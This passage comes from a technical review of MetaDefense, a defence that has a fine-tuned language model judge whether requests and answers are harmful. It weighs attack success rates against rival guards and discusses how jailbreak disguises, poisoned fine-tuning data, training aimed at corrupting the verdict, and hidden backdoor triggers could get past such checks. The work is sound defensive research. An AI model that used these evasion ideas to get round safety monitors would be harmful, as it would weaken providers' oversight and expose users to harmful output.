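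If Jiang and Pan did count unflagged requests, the combined system is somewhat safer than its published rates indicate. Some of the requests that got past the first check may have received a refusal or a harmless answer, which the second check correctly left unflagged. Counting this way would also explain why the mid-generation check alone seems to do better on prefix injection (10.4%) than on direct requests (25.1%), even though it was trained only on direct requests. The model refuses direct requests more often, and each refusal would count as a miss.

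The same way of counting could also make the system look safer than it is. If the server stopped an answer after a hundred harmful tokens, the attack would count as blocked, although the user might already have read them. Jiang and Pan's code is public, so other researchers could check whether this happens by saving the outputs and judging them separately.

### Comparison with separate guards

MetaDefense did much better than the original Llama Guard, but worse than a separate classifier trained on the same kind of data. Booster combined with Llama Guard still allowed 22.2% to 29.5% of disguised requests on LLaMA-2-7B, 28.8% to 37.0% on Qwen, and 26.2% to 30.7% on LLaMA-3.2.

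Jiang and Pan also tested Llama Guard without Booster, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on news stories. It allowed 27.2% of direct harmful requests, 29.1% of those disguised with prefix injection, 37.9% with role play and 36.8% with refusal suppression. Disguises explain only part of this failure, because more than a quarter of the direct requests also got through. Since the two defences use different definitions of harm, the comparison may partly measure how closely each definition matches the test. It is also little guide to the performance of newer guards such as Qwen3Guard, which Jiang and Pan didn't test.

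LLM-Classifier is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same alignment data as MetaDefense. It had a lower attack success rate than MetaDefense in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and request type. Averaged over all 12, the rate was 1.1% for the classifier and 3.6% for MetaDefense. The largest gap was for refusal suppression on Qwen, at 0.4% for the classifier and 11.1% for MetaDefense. MetaDefense had a clearly lower rate only for role play on LLaMA-3.2, at 1.5% compared with 8.1% for the classifier.

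In the paper's summary, Jiang and Pan claim consistently lower attack success than every kind of rival, which is too strong. Their claim in the main text that MetaDefense comes close to the classifier with half the memory is more reasonable. The classifier may do better because it performs only one task, or because the customer never trains it. Jiang and Pan didn't separate these explanations, but they could have done so by training a second copy of MetaDefense's model without the customer's data and using it only for verdicts.

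A check that runs at inference can still fail after a customer fine-tunes the model. RobustKV, another inference-time defence, removes from the KV cache the tokens that receive little attention, on the assumption that these include the harmful part of a disguised request. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it let through at most 5.2% of attacks without harmful fine-tuning, but between 31.7% and 64.5% after it. Jiang and Pan attribute the increase to the customer's training, which they say makes the model give more attention to the harmful words, so RobustKV keeps them. MetaDefense also depends on a model that the customer has trained, but its verdicts remained far more reliable in the same experiment.

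### Time, memory and accuracy

MetaDefense takes little time to run. For harmful requests under refusal suppression on LLaMA-2-7B, it took 0.56 seconds on average, compared with 4.77 seconds for ordinary safety training and 2.05 seconds for Booster with Llama Guard. LLM-Classifier was faster still, at 0.08 seconds. MetaDefense does not speed up answers to harmless requests. On maths problems, it took 3.67 seconds per answer, about 4% longer than the 3.52 seconds taken by the model without added safety training.

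Like Llama Guard, LLM-Classifier doubles the memory needed, from 26.3 GB to 52.6 GB. The 26.3 GB is roughly four bytes for each of the model's 7 billion parameters. Many providers store each parameter in two bytes, which would halve both figures and let the model and its classifier fit in about the memory that Jiang and Pan report for MetaDefense alone. The classifier would still double the memory unless several customers' models shared it.

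A more serious drawback is lower accuracy on maths. On LLaMA-2-7B with direct requests, maths accuracy was 14.6% with MetaDefense and 18.9% with no added safety training, so the model solved almost a quarter fewer problems. Average accuracy over the three tasks fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, because an improvement in news sorting, from 83.4% to 86.9%, offset most of the loss in maths.

The chat models also lost some accuracy on GSM8K. These figures, in per cent, are again from the experiments with direct requests:

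| Model | No added safety training | Ordinary safety training | MetaDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.7 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.2 | 57.3 | 61.1 |

Ordinary safety training reduced maths accuracy more than MetaDefense did on all three models, so a provider that would otherwise use it would lose no maths accuracy by switching to MetaDefense. On LLaMA-2-7B, the pre-generation check refused no maths problems, so MetaDefense's loss there probably comes from the extra training rather than from false refusals. LLM-Classifier avoids the loss because it doesn't change the model that solves the problems.

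### A test by another group

The main outside evidence comes from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), who compared MetaDefense with their own defence, TSSF, in *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks*. TSSF uses small classifiers on the model's hidden states to detect harmful requests, and sends those requests through layers edited to produce refusals.

They tested Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and InnoSpark-7B, a model built for education. The test requests concerned misconduct in education, such as cheating in exams, and had no disguise. A different language model, GLM-4.5-Flash, judged the answers. The customer's task was news sorting for Qwen3, and apparently for the other two models as well. All figures are in per cent:

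| Model | Harmful share of upload | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, MetaDefense | Task accuracy, undefended | Task accuracy, MetaDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 33.1 | 8.1 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
| | 10 | 42.0 | 4.3 | 87.6 | 80.5 |
| | 20 | 50.1 | 0.9 | 88.4 | 80.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0 | 33.9 | 22.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| | 10 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 90.3 | 83.8 |
| | 20 | 98.3 | 2.0 | 89.4 | 55.8 |
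| InnoSpark-7B | 0 | 37.1 | 24.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| | 10 | 97.1 | 15.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| | 20 | 98.9 | 21.6 | 85.6 | 79.0 |

On Qwen3 and LLaMA-3.2, MetaDefense stopped nearly all attacks after a poisoned upload, while TSSF let through about 15% to 17%. These results come from researchers with a rival method, who had little reason to exaggerate MetaDefense's strength, so they are good evidence that it works against direct requests. MetaDefense did less well on InnoSpark, where up to a fifth of attacks still succeeded.

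The high rates after harmless uploads are harder to explain. On LLaMA-3.2 and InnoSpark, MetaDefense stopped only about a third of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model. Misconduct in education may be unlike the harmful requests in MetaDefense's alignment data, so the check might miss it. But on LLaMA-3.2, the check did much better on the same test requests after poisoned uploads. Perhaps the harmful examples in those uploads helped the model detect such requests, though Yi and colleagues don't test this. In Jiang and Pan's experiment with prefix injection on LLaMA-2-7B, the rate after a harmless upload was only 0.6%.

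The accuracy results are much worse than Jiang and Pan's. With 20% harmful data on Qwen3, accuracy on film reviews was 95.3% without MetaDefense and 52.9% with it, which is close to guessing because the task has two possible answers. Maths accuracy fell from 71.1% to 49.8%. In Jiang and Pan's main experiments, accuracy on film reviews with MetaDefense was never below 91.7%.

A difference this large suggests that something went wrong in one setup, such as too much training or a check that refused ordinary film reviews. Yi and colleagues had less reason than Jiang and Pan to tune MetaDefense carefully. Their tables may also contain an error, because TSSF's attack success rates on the two poisoned uploads, 14.94% and 16.67%, are identical for Qwen3 and LLaMA-3.2. A provider couldn't assume that Jiang and Pan's small accuracy losses would carry over to another model, though Yi and colleagues'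 results don't show that MetaDefense has to damage accuracy this badly.

Refusing early saves time. On harmful requests, the average generation time per token with MetaDefense was 28% to 42% of the time without a defence. Yi and colleagues attribute this to MetaDefense's fixed refusal message, which the model doesn't have to write token by token.

### Single runs, small models and fixed disguises

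Jiang and Pan say they ran each experiment only once because the experiments are expensive and the improvements are large. This is reasonable for the main result, because chance is very unlikely to turn a rate of 60% or 70% into one below 10%. It's less convincing for small differences, such as the one between 7.5% and 7.2% in the ablation.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports attack success rates for ordinary safety training and Vaccine with margins of 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much such results vary. Most of those rates are above 40%, and the margins would probably be smaller for rates near zero. Still, MetaDefense's weak point on each model could be partly due to a single unlucky training run.

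All the models in the main experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and have 3 or 7 billion parameters, while providers now offer fine-tuning on much larger ones. A larger model might recognise harmful requests more reliably, but it can also follow more complicated disguises, so the overall effect is hard to predict. Yi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which is newer but not much larger, and they tested no disguises after fine-tuning.

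The choice of measure could also affect the comparison between defences. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared Vaccine, Booster and a combination of the two after harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's moderation model rated the combination's content safest, but the combination refused only 20% of harmful requests. Booster alone refused 50%, although its content was slightly less safe. Jiang and Pan use one automatic judge and report no human check of its decisions. MetaDefense's lead over the training-based defences is probably too large to depend on the judge, but its ranking relative to LLM-Classifier might change with a different one.

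The three handwritten disguises are also a narrow sample. None hides the request in code, translates it, spreads it over several messages or rewrites it to sound respectable. On the Llama models, Latent Guard did much worse on persuasive rewriting than on fixed templates. MetaDefense could have the same weakness despite its low rates on the three templates.

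## Whether the checks survive an attacker who trains against them

MetaDefense detects harm using the same weights that the customer's data changes. Training on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, so it might also make the model classify harmful requests as harmless. The server would then let those requests through, and little else would stop them, because MetaDefense relies on the provider's software for most refusals.

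The verdict on a request x depends on a margin:

m(θ) = log P_θ("harmful" | x, q) − log P_θ("harmless" | x, q)

Here θ is the model's weights and q is the server's question. The server refuses if the margin m is above zero. If the customer's training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the margin changes by roughly ∇m(θ) · Δ. The risk therefore depends on how far the weights move and whether they move in a direction that affects the margin. Longer training or a higher learning rate moves them further, and data chosen to corrupt the verdict would move them in a more damaging direction.

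### False labels and heavier training

Jiang and Pan tried to mislead the checks by adding sentences to the customer's data that call the request and the answer harmless. On Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, attacks then succeeded 0.1% of the time with film reviews and news stories, and 0.2% with maths problems. The added sentences changed each rate by at most 0.1 percentage points and hardly changed task accuracy.

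The paper concludes that the checks don't depend on surface wording, but this test can't establish that because it rules out only a crude form of the attack. It compares the false labels with direct requests, which the checks already blocked almost perfectly on this model. Refusal suppression, which succeeded 11.1% of the time, would have been a harder starting point. The false labels were also only statements in the text, and the data were not designed to change the verdict itself.

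A second test made the customer's training longer. These are attack success rates in per cent on Qwen for prefix injection, with news sorting as the legitimate task:

| Defence | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 41.4 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| RepNoise | 64.6 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| Vaccine | 53.7 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| BackdoorAlign | 53.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| PTST | 63.5 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
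| Booster | 59.4 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| MetaDefense | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The longest attack makes 100 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of ten, which amounts to 10,000 weight updates. MetaDefense's alignment stage on Qwen, which trained the model to give its verdict, also made 10,000 updates, but at 50 times the learning rate. If both used the same kind of optimiser and a constant learning rate, the longest attack could move the weights only about a fiftieth as far as the alignment stage did, and the default attack of 20 passes only about a 250th as far.

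Still, training at this low rate did a lot of damage to refusals. Between 20 and 100 passes, the attack success rate rose by 33 points after ordinary safety training and by 0.4 points with MetaDefense. The verdict was much more durable than refusals under the same attack. The internal signals of harm that other researchers found after harmful fine-tuning may help explain this. A simpler explanation is that the harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse, but don't directly train it to give the wrong verdict. An attacker who trained the model to give wrong verdicts would remove that advantage.

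Jiang and Pan also varied the poison ratio, this time on LLaMA-2-7B, again with prefix injection and news sorting. MetaDefense let through 0.6% of attacks with no harmful examples, 0.3% at a ratio of 5%, 0.2% at 10%, 0.8% at 20% and 1.0% at 30%. At 30%, the other defences let through between 65.2% and 81.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between MetaDefense's results could be due to chance.

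This tests the shared-weights objection fairly directly, because the customer's training is the main way prefix injection can affect this model's verdict on the request. But the largest upload had only 300 harmful examples, and a customer could send more. The test also leaves out role play, which got past the checks more often on this model.

The most important gap in these tests is that they all used a learning rate of 0.00001. Microsoft lets customers apply a multiplier to the rate, so a customer may be able to move the weights further in each update. A provider using MetaDefense could cap the multiplier, but would first need to know how high the rate can go before the verdict becomes unreliable.

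### An inference-time defence that failed

Fine-tuning can still weaken a defence that runs at inference, as it did with RobustKV, which removes tokens that receive little attention. The table gives Jiang and Pan's attack success rates, in per cent, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat for each kind of request, before and after fine-tuning on news stories with 10% harmful examples. The last column gives the rates for the same attack on the model with no added defence.

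| Request | RobustKV before fine-tuning | RobustKV after | No added defence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.7 | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| Prefix injection | 3.0 | 64.5 | 73.0 |
| Role play | 1.3 | 31.7 | 72.9 |
| Refusal suppression | 5.2 | 62.5 | 66.9 |

After fine-tuning, RobustKV still prevents more than half of the successful role-play attacks, but it helps little with the other requests.

Jiang and Pan attribute the collapse to a shift in the model's attention, but the loss of refusals probably explains part of it too. Qi and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already refuses nearly all direct harmful requests before fine-tuning, so little of the 0.7% can be credited to RobustKV. Because a direct request also has no disguise to remove, the defence depends on the model's own refusal.

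Adding training-based defences to RobustKV gave mixed results. With RepNoise, it let through 5.9% of role-play attacks, but 41.1% of prefix-injection attacks and 56.6% of refusal-suppression attacks. With Vaccine, it let through between 13.2% and 59.9%, depending on the request.

The customer's training happened to change the attention pattern that RobustKV relies on, whereas MetaDefense relies on the model's answer to a question, which the same kind of training has so far left mostly intact. Nothing in MetaDefense's training guarantees that this observed difference will hold under other attacks.

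### More training and a wider search

Tests of other defences give reason to doubt results from a single attack setting. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker who has the weights keeps training. They applied each of six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, and saved 21 checkpoints in each of the 72 runs.

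A judge model used the StrongREJECT measure to score answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 and a smallest rise of 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

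The clearest exception was VAA, a defence that trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst. On Zephyr-7B-β, VAA never scored above 0.069. But the defended model was much less capable from the start, with a capability score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. Each run used only one random seed, and all runs used the same collection of harmful data.

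Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences erode because each method prepares the model for only a limited attack, such as a disturbance up to a fixed size or a single simulated training step. An attacker can train past that limit, and nothing maintains the protection afterwards.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 models with public weights, five of which already had an added defence. For each pair of attack and model, an automatic search tried 40 settings. It kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

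On 14 of the 21 models, the worst attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with a jailbreak prompt. The customer in Jiang and Pan's experiments does something similar with disguise templates, so they chose a relevant kind of attack. However, jailbreak-tuning's average score of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.81 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning with LoRA.

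Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three models and attacked them in the same way. With Booster and three other defences, average harmfulness after the attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Larger models were vulnerable too. With 64 harmful examples and a search over 30 settings, the attack raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's harmfulness to 0.93.

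One review found that developers often report that a defence withstands thousands of harmful training steps or more, while in independent tests the best defences withstood only several hundred. MetaDefense's figure of 10,000 updates also comes from its developers, and nine tenths of the examples in those updates were harmless.

### What carries over to a fine-tuning service

Both studies assume that the attacker has downloaded the model and controls every detail of its training. A fine-tuning service, however, can limit the number of passes, the learning rate and the amount of data. It can also alter the training job, as Antibody does by giving suspicious examples less weight. Zloczower and colleagues leave that part of Antibody out of their analysis because it requires the provider to control training. We can therefore learn little from their results about defences that combine several stages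 on a service.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, closer to what a restricted service would allow, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Before they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both ended with a harmfulness score of 0.56. After tuning, the score was 0.07 for Qwen3 and 0.41 for Llama-3. The Qwen3 result supports the suspicion that Booster's settings caused its failure on Jiang and Pan's Qwen model. Tuning didn't help against the full attack, which still produced scores of at least 0.82.

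Few providers could enforce a limit of 64 steps. An honest customer with 10,000 examples would need 1,000 steps to train on each example once in batches of ten, and the default attack on MetaDefense takes 2,000 steps. Looser limits would still make attacks harder, but we don't know by how much.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can also search for a better attack by paying for several training jobs and keeping the most harmful model. Each job costs money and leaves a record with the provider, so the customer would probably run fewer than 40 trials per attack. They could still try many more settings than the single one used in most of Jiang and Pan's experiments.

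Neither study tested MetaDefense or any other check made at inference. The argument about limited attacks partly applies to MetaDefense. The provider's software will still prompt the model with the check question however the customer has changed the model, which gives MetaDefense an advantage over defences that rely on trained refusals alone. But its training loss has no term that keeps the model's answer stable when the weights change.

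A stronger test would use the attack from *A Few Steps Further*. At its highest setting, that attack uses ten times Jiang and Pan's learning rate and trains the model on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, from a set of 9,000. Jiang and Pan's longest run used 10,000, counting repeats, from a set of 100. If MetaDefense's verdicts survived this attack, the case that ordinary fine-tuning leaves them intact would be much stronger. The test would not show whether the verdicts survive training data designed to change them.

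### Moving the judge out of the customer's reach

A provider can avoid the shared-weights problem by running its checks on weights that the customer never trains. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) illustrate the appeal of this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They trained three models to obey one simple rule, never to write the word "purple". The models almost always obeyed on ordinary prompts, but they obeyed at most 3.5% of the time when an automatic search added text to the prompt.

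After training on examples of such added text, the models obeyed every time when given new text from the same kind of search, but at most 8.7% of the time when the search ran again on the retrained models. A program that scans the output for the word doesn't have this weakness.

These attackers changed prompts, not weights, but a customer who trains against MetaDefense would also be adapting to the defence. Matching words can't catch every harmful answer, so a real judge has to be a trained classifier and will make mistakes. But if the judge is frozen, its verdict on a request depends only on the request, so the customer can't change it through the poison ratio, the learning rate or the number of passes. Jiang and Pan's LLM-Classifier works this way, and it let through fewer attacks than MetaDefense on average.

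The usual choice would be a separate guard model. Widely used open guards have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, their weights take between 4 and 54 GB. The smaller 0.6-billion-parameter guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) needs about 1.2 GB for its weights and 0.11 MB of cache per token.

A second option is to use the provider's original model, without the customer's training, as the judge. With LoRA, the server can keep the customer's correction separate from the original matrix W, switch it off to ask the question about harmfulness, and switch it on again to write the answer. This would need almost no extra memory for weights, because one copy of W can serve as the judge and as the base for every customer's model. Jiang and Pan didn't test it.

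The server would lose the shared cache. The customer's correction changes the keys and values, so the original weights can't use the ones the tuned model stored. In the earlier example of a 60-token request and a 12-token question, the server would process 132 tokens instead of 72 before starting the answer. It can discard the judge's cache after checking the request, but has to keep it if it also checks the answer.

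The table compares the overhead for a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B, at two bytes per number. The figures for the small guard come from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. The others are estimates based on model size. The second row assumes a rank-32 LoRA correction on four matrices in each layer.

| Judge | Extra memory for weights | Extra cache per token | Can the customer's training change the verdict? |
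|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned model, as in MetaDefense | None | None | Yes |
| Original weights, correction off | 0.07 GB | 0.5 MB | No |
| Guard with 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 0.11 MB | No |
| Guard with 7 billion parameters | 13 GB | 0.5 MB | No |

Using the original weights as the judge would take about 0.2 GB of extra cache for a 60-token request and a 320-token answer. It would also roughly double the arithmetic, because the judge has to process every token the tuned model writes. The added delay could be much smaller than that suggests, because the judge can process 32 new tokens and the question in a single pass, so ten checks add only ten passes to the 320 that write the answer. On a lightly loaded server, a pass over a few dozen tokens takes little longer than a pass over one. On a busy server, the extra arithmetic would reduce how many customers it can serve.

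Guards that read a text in both directions at once, like the one in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), are a poor fit for repeated checks. Their internal states for earlier words change whenever the answer grows, so they must reprocess the whole text at each check. With a check every 32 tokens, such a guard would process 2,360 tokens over the example exchange, while a judge that reads from left to right and keeps its own cache would process about 500, including its questions. The two-way design makes more sense for a single check on the request.

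The provider could also train the judge as a separate LoRA correction. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* lists two guards that their developers adapted with LoRA, so the technique can produce a working classifier. The server would apply the judge's correction for verdicts and the customer's for answers, both on the same original weights. Another advantage over MetaDefense is that the model that writes for customers would not be trained on the harmful answers the judge needs. That model could then have ordinary refusal training as a second defence.

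A frozen judge can also be evaded, because the customer can train the tuned model on things the judge was never trained on, such as an unusual way of writing requests and answers. If the judge can't understand an exchange, it may pass something harmful. A provider could guard against this by using the tuned model as a second judge and refusing if either verdict is "harmful". An attacker would then have to corrupt one judge and evade the other with the same request. The tuned model's verdict would take little extra compute because it can use that model's cache, but two judges would cause more false refusals than one.

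### Screening the data and testing the finished model

Screening uploaded training data would catch careless attackers, and it could include a check for text that resembles the server's own questions. But screening isn't enough, because Hossain and colleagues confirmed that harmless data can also weaken refusals.

Testing the model after the customer's fine-tuning job is more useful because it measures the model's verdicts directly. The provider could keep a private set of harmful and harmless requests, have the fine-tuned model classify them, and withhold the model if its error rate has risen. This would take little compute, since a thousand 60-token requests, each with the 12-token question, total 72,000 input tokens, and the model doesn't have to generate any answers.

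Such a test could still miss a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the trigger can be a long passage or a theme as well as a particular word, so the provider can't try every possibility. A customer who made the verdict fail only when a trigger is present could pass the provider's test and use the trigger later. The training would not plant such a backdoor in a frozen judge.
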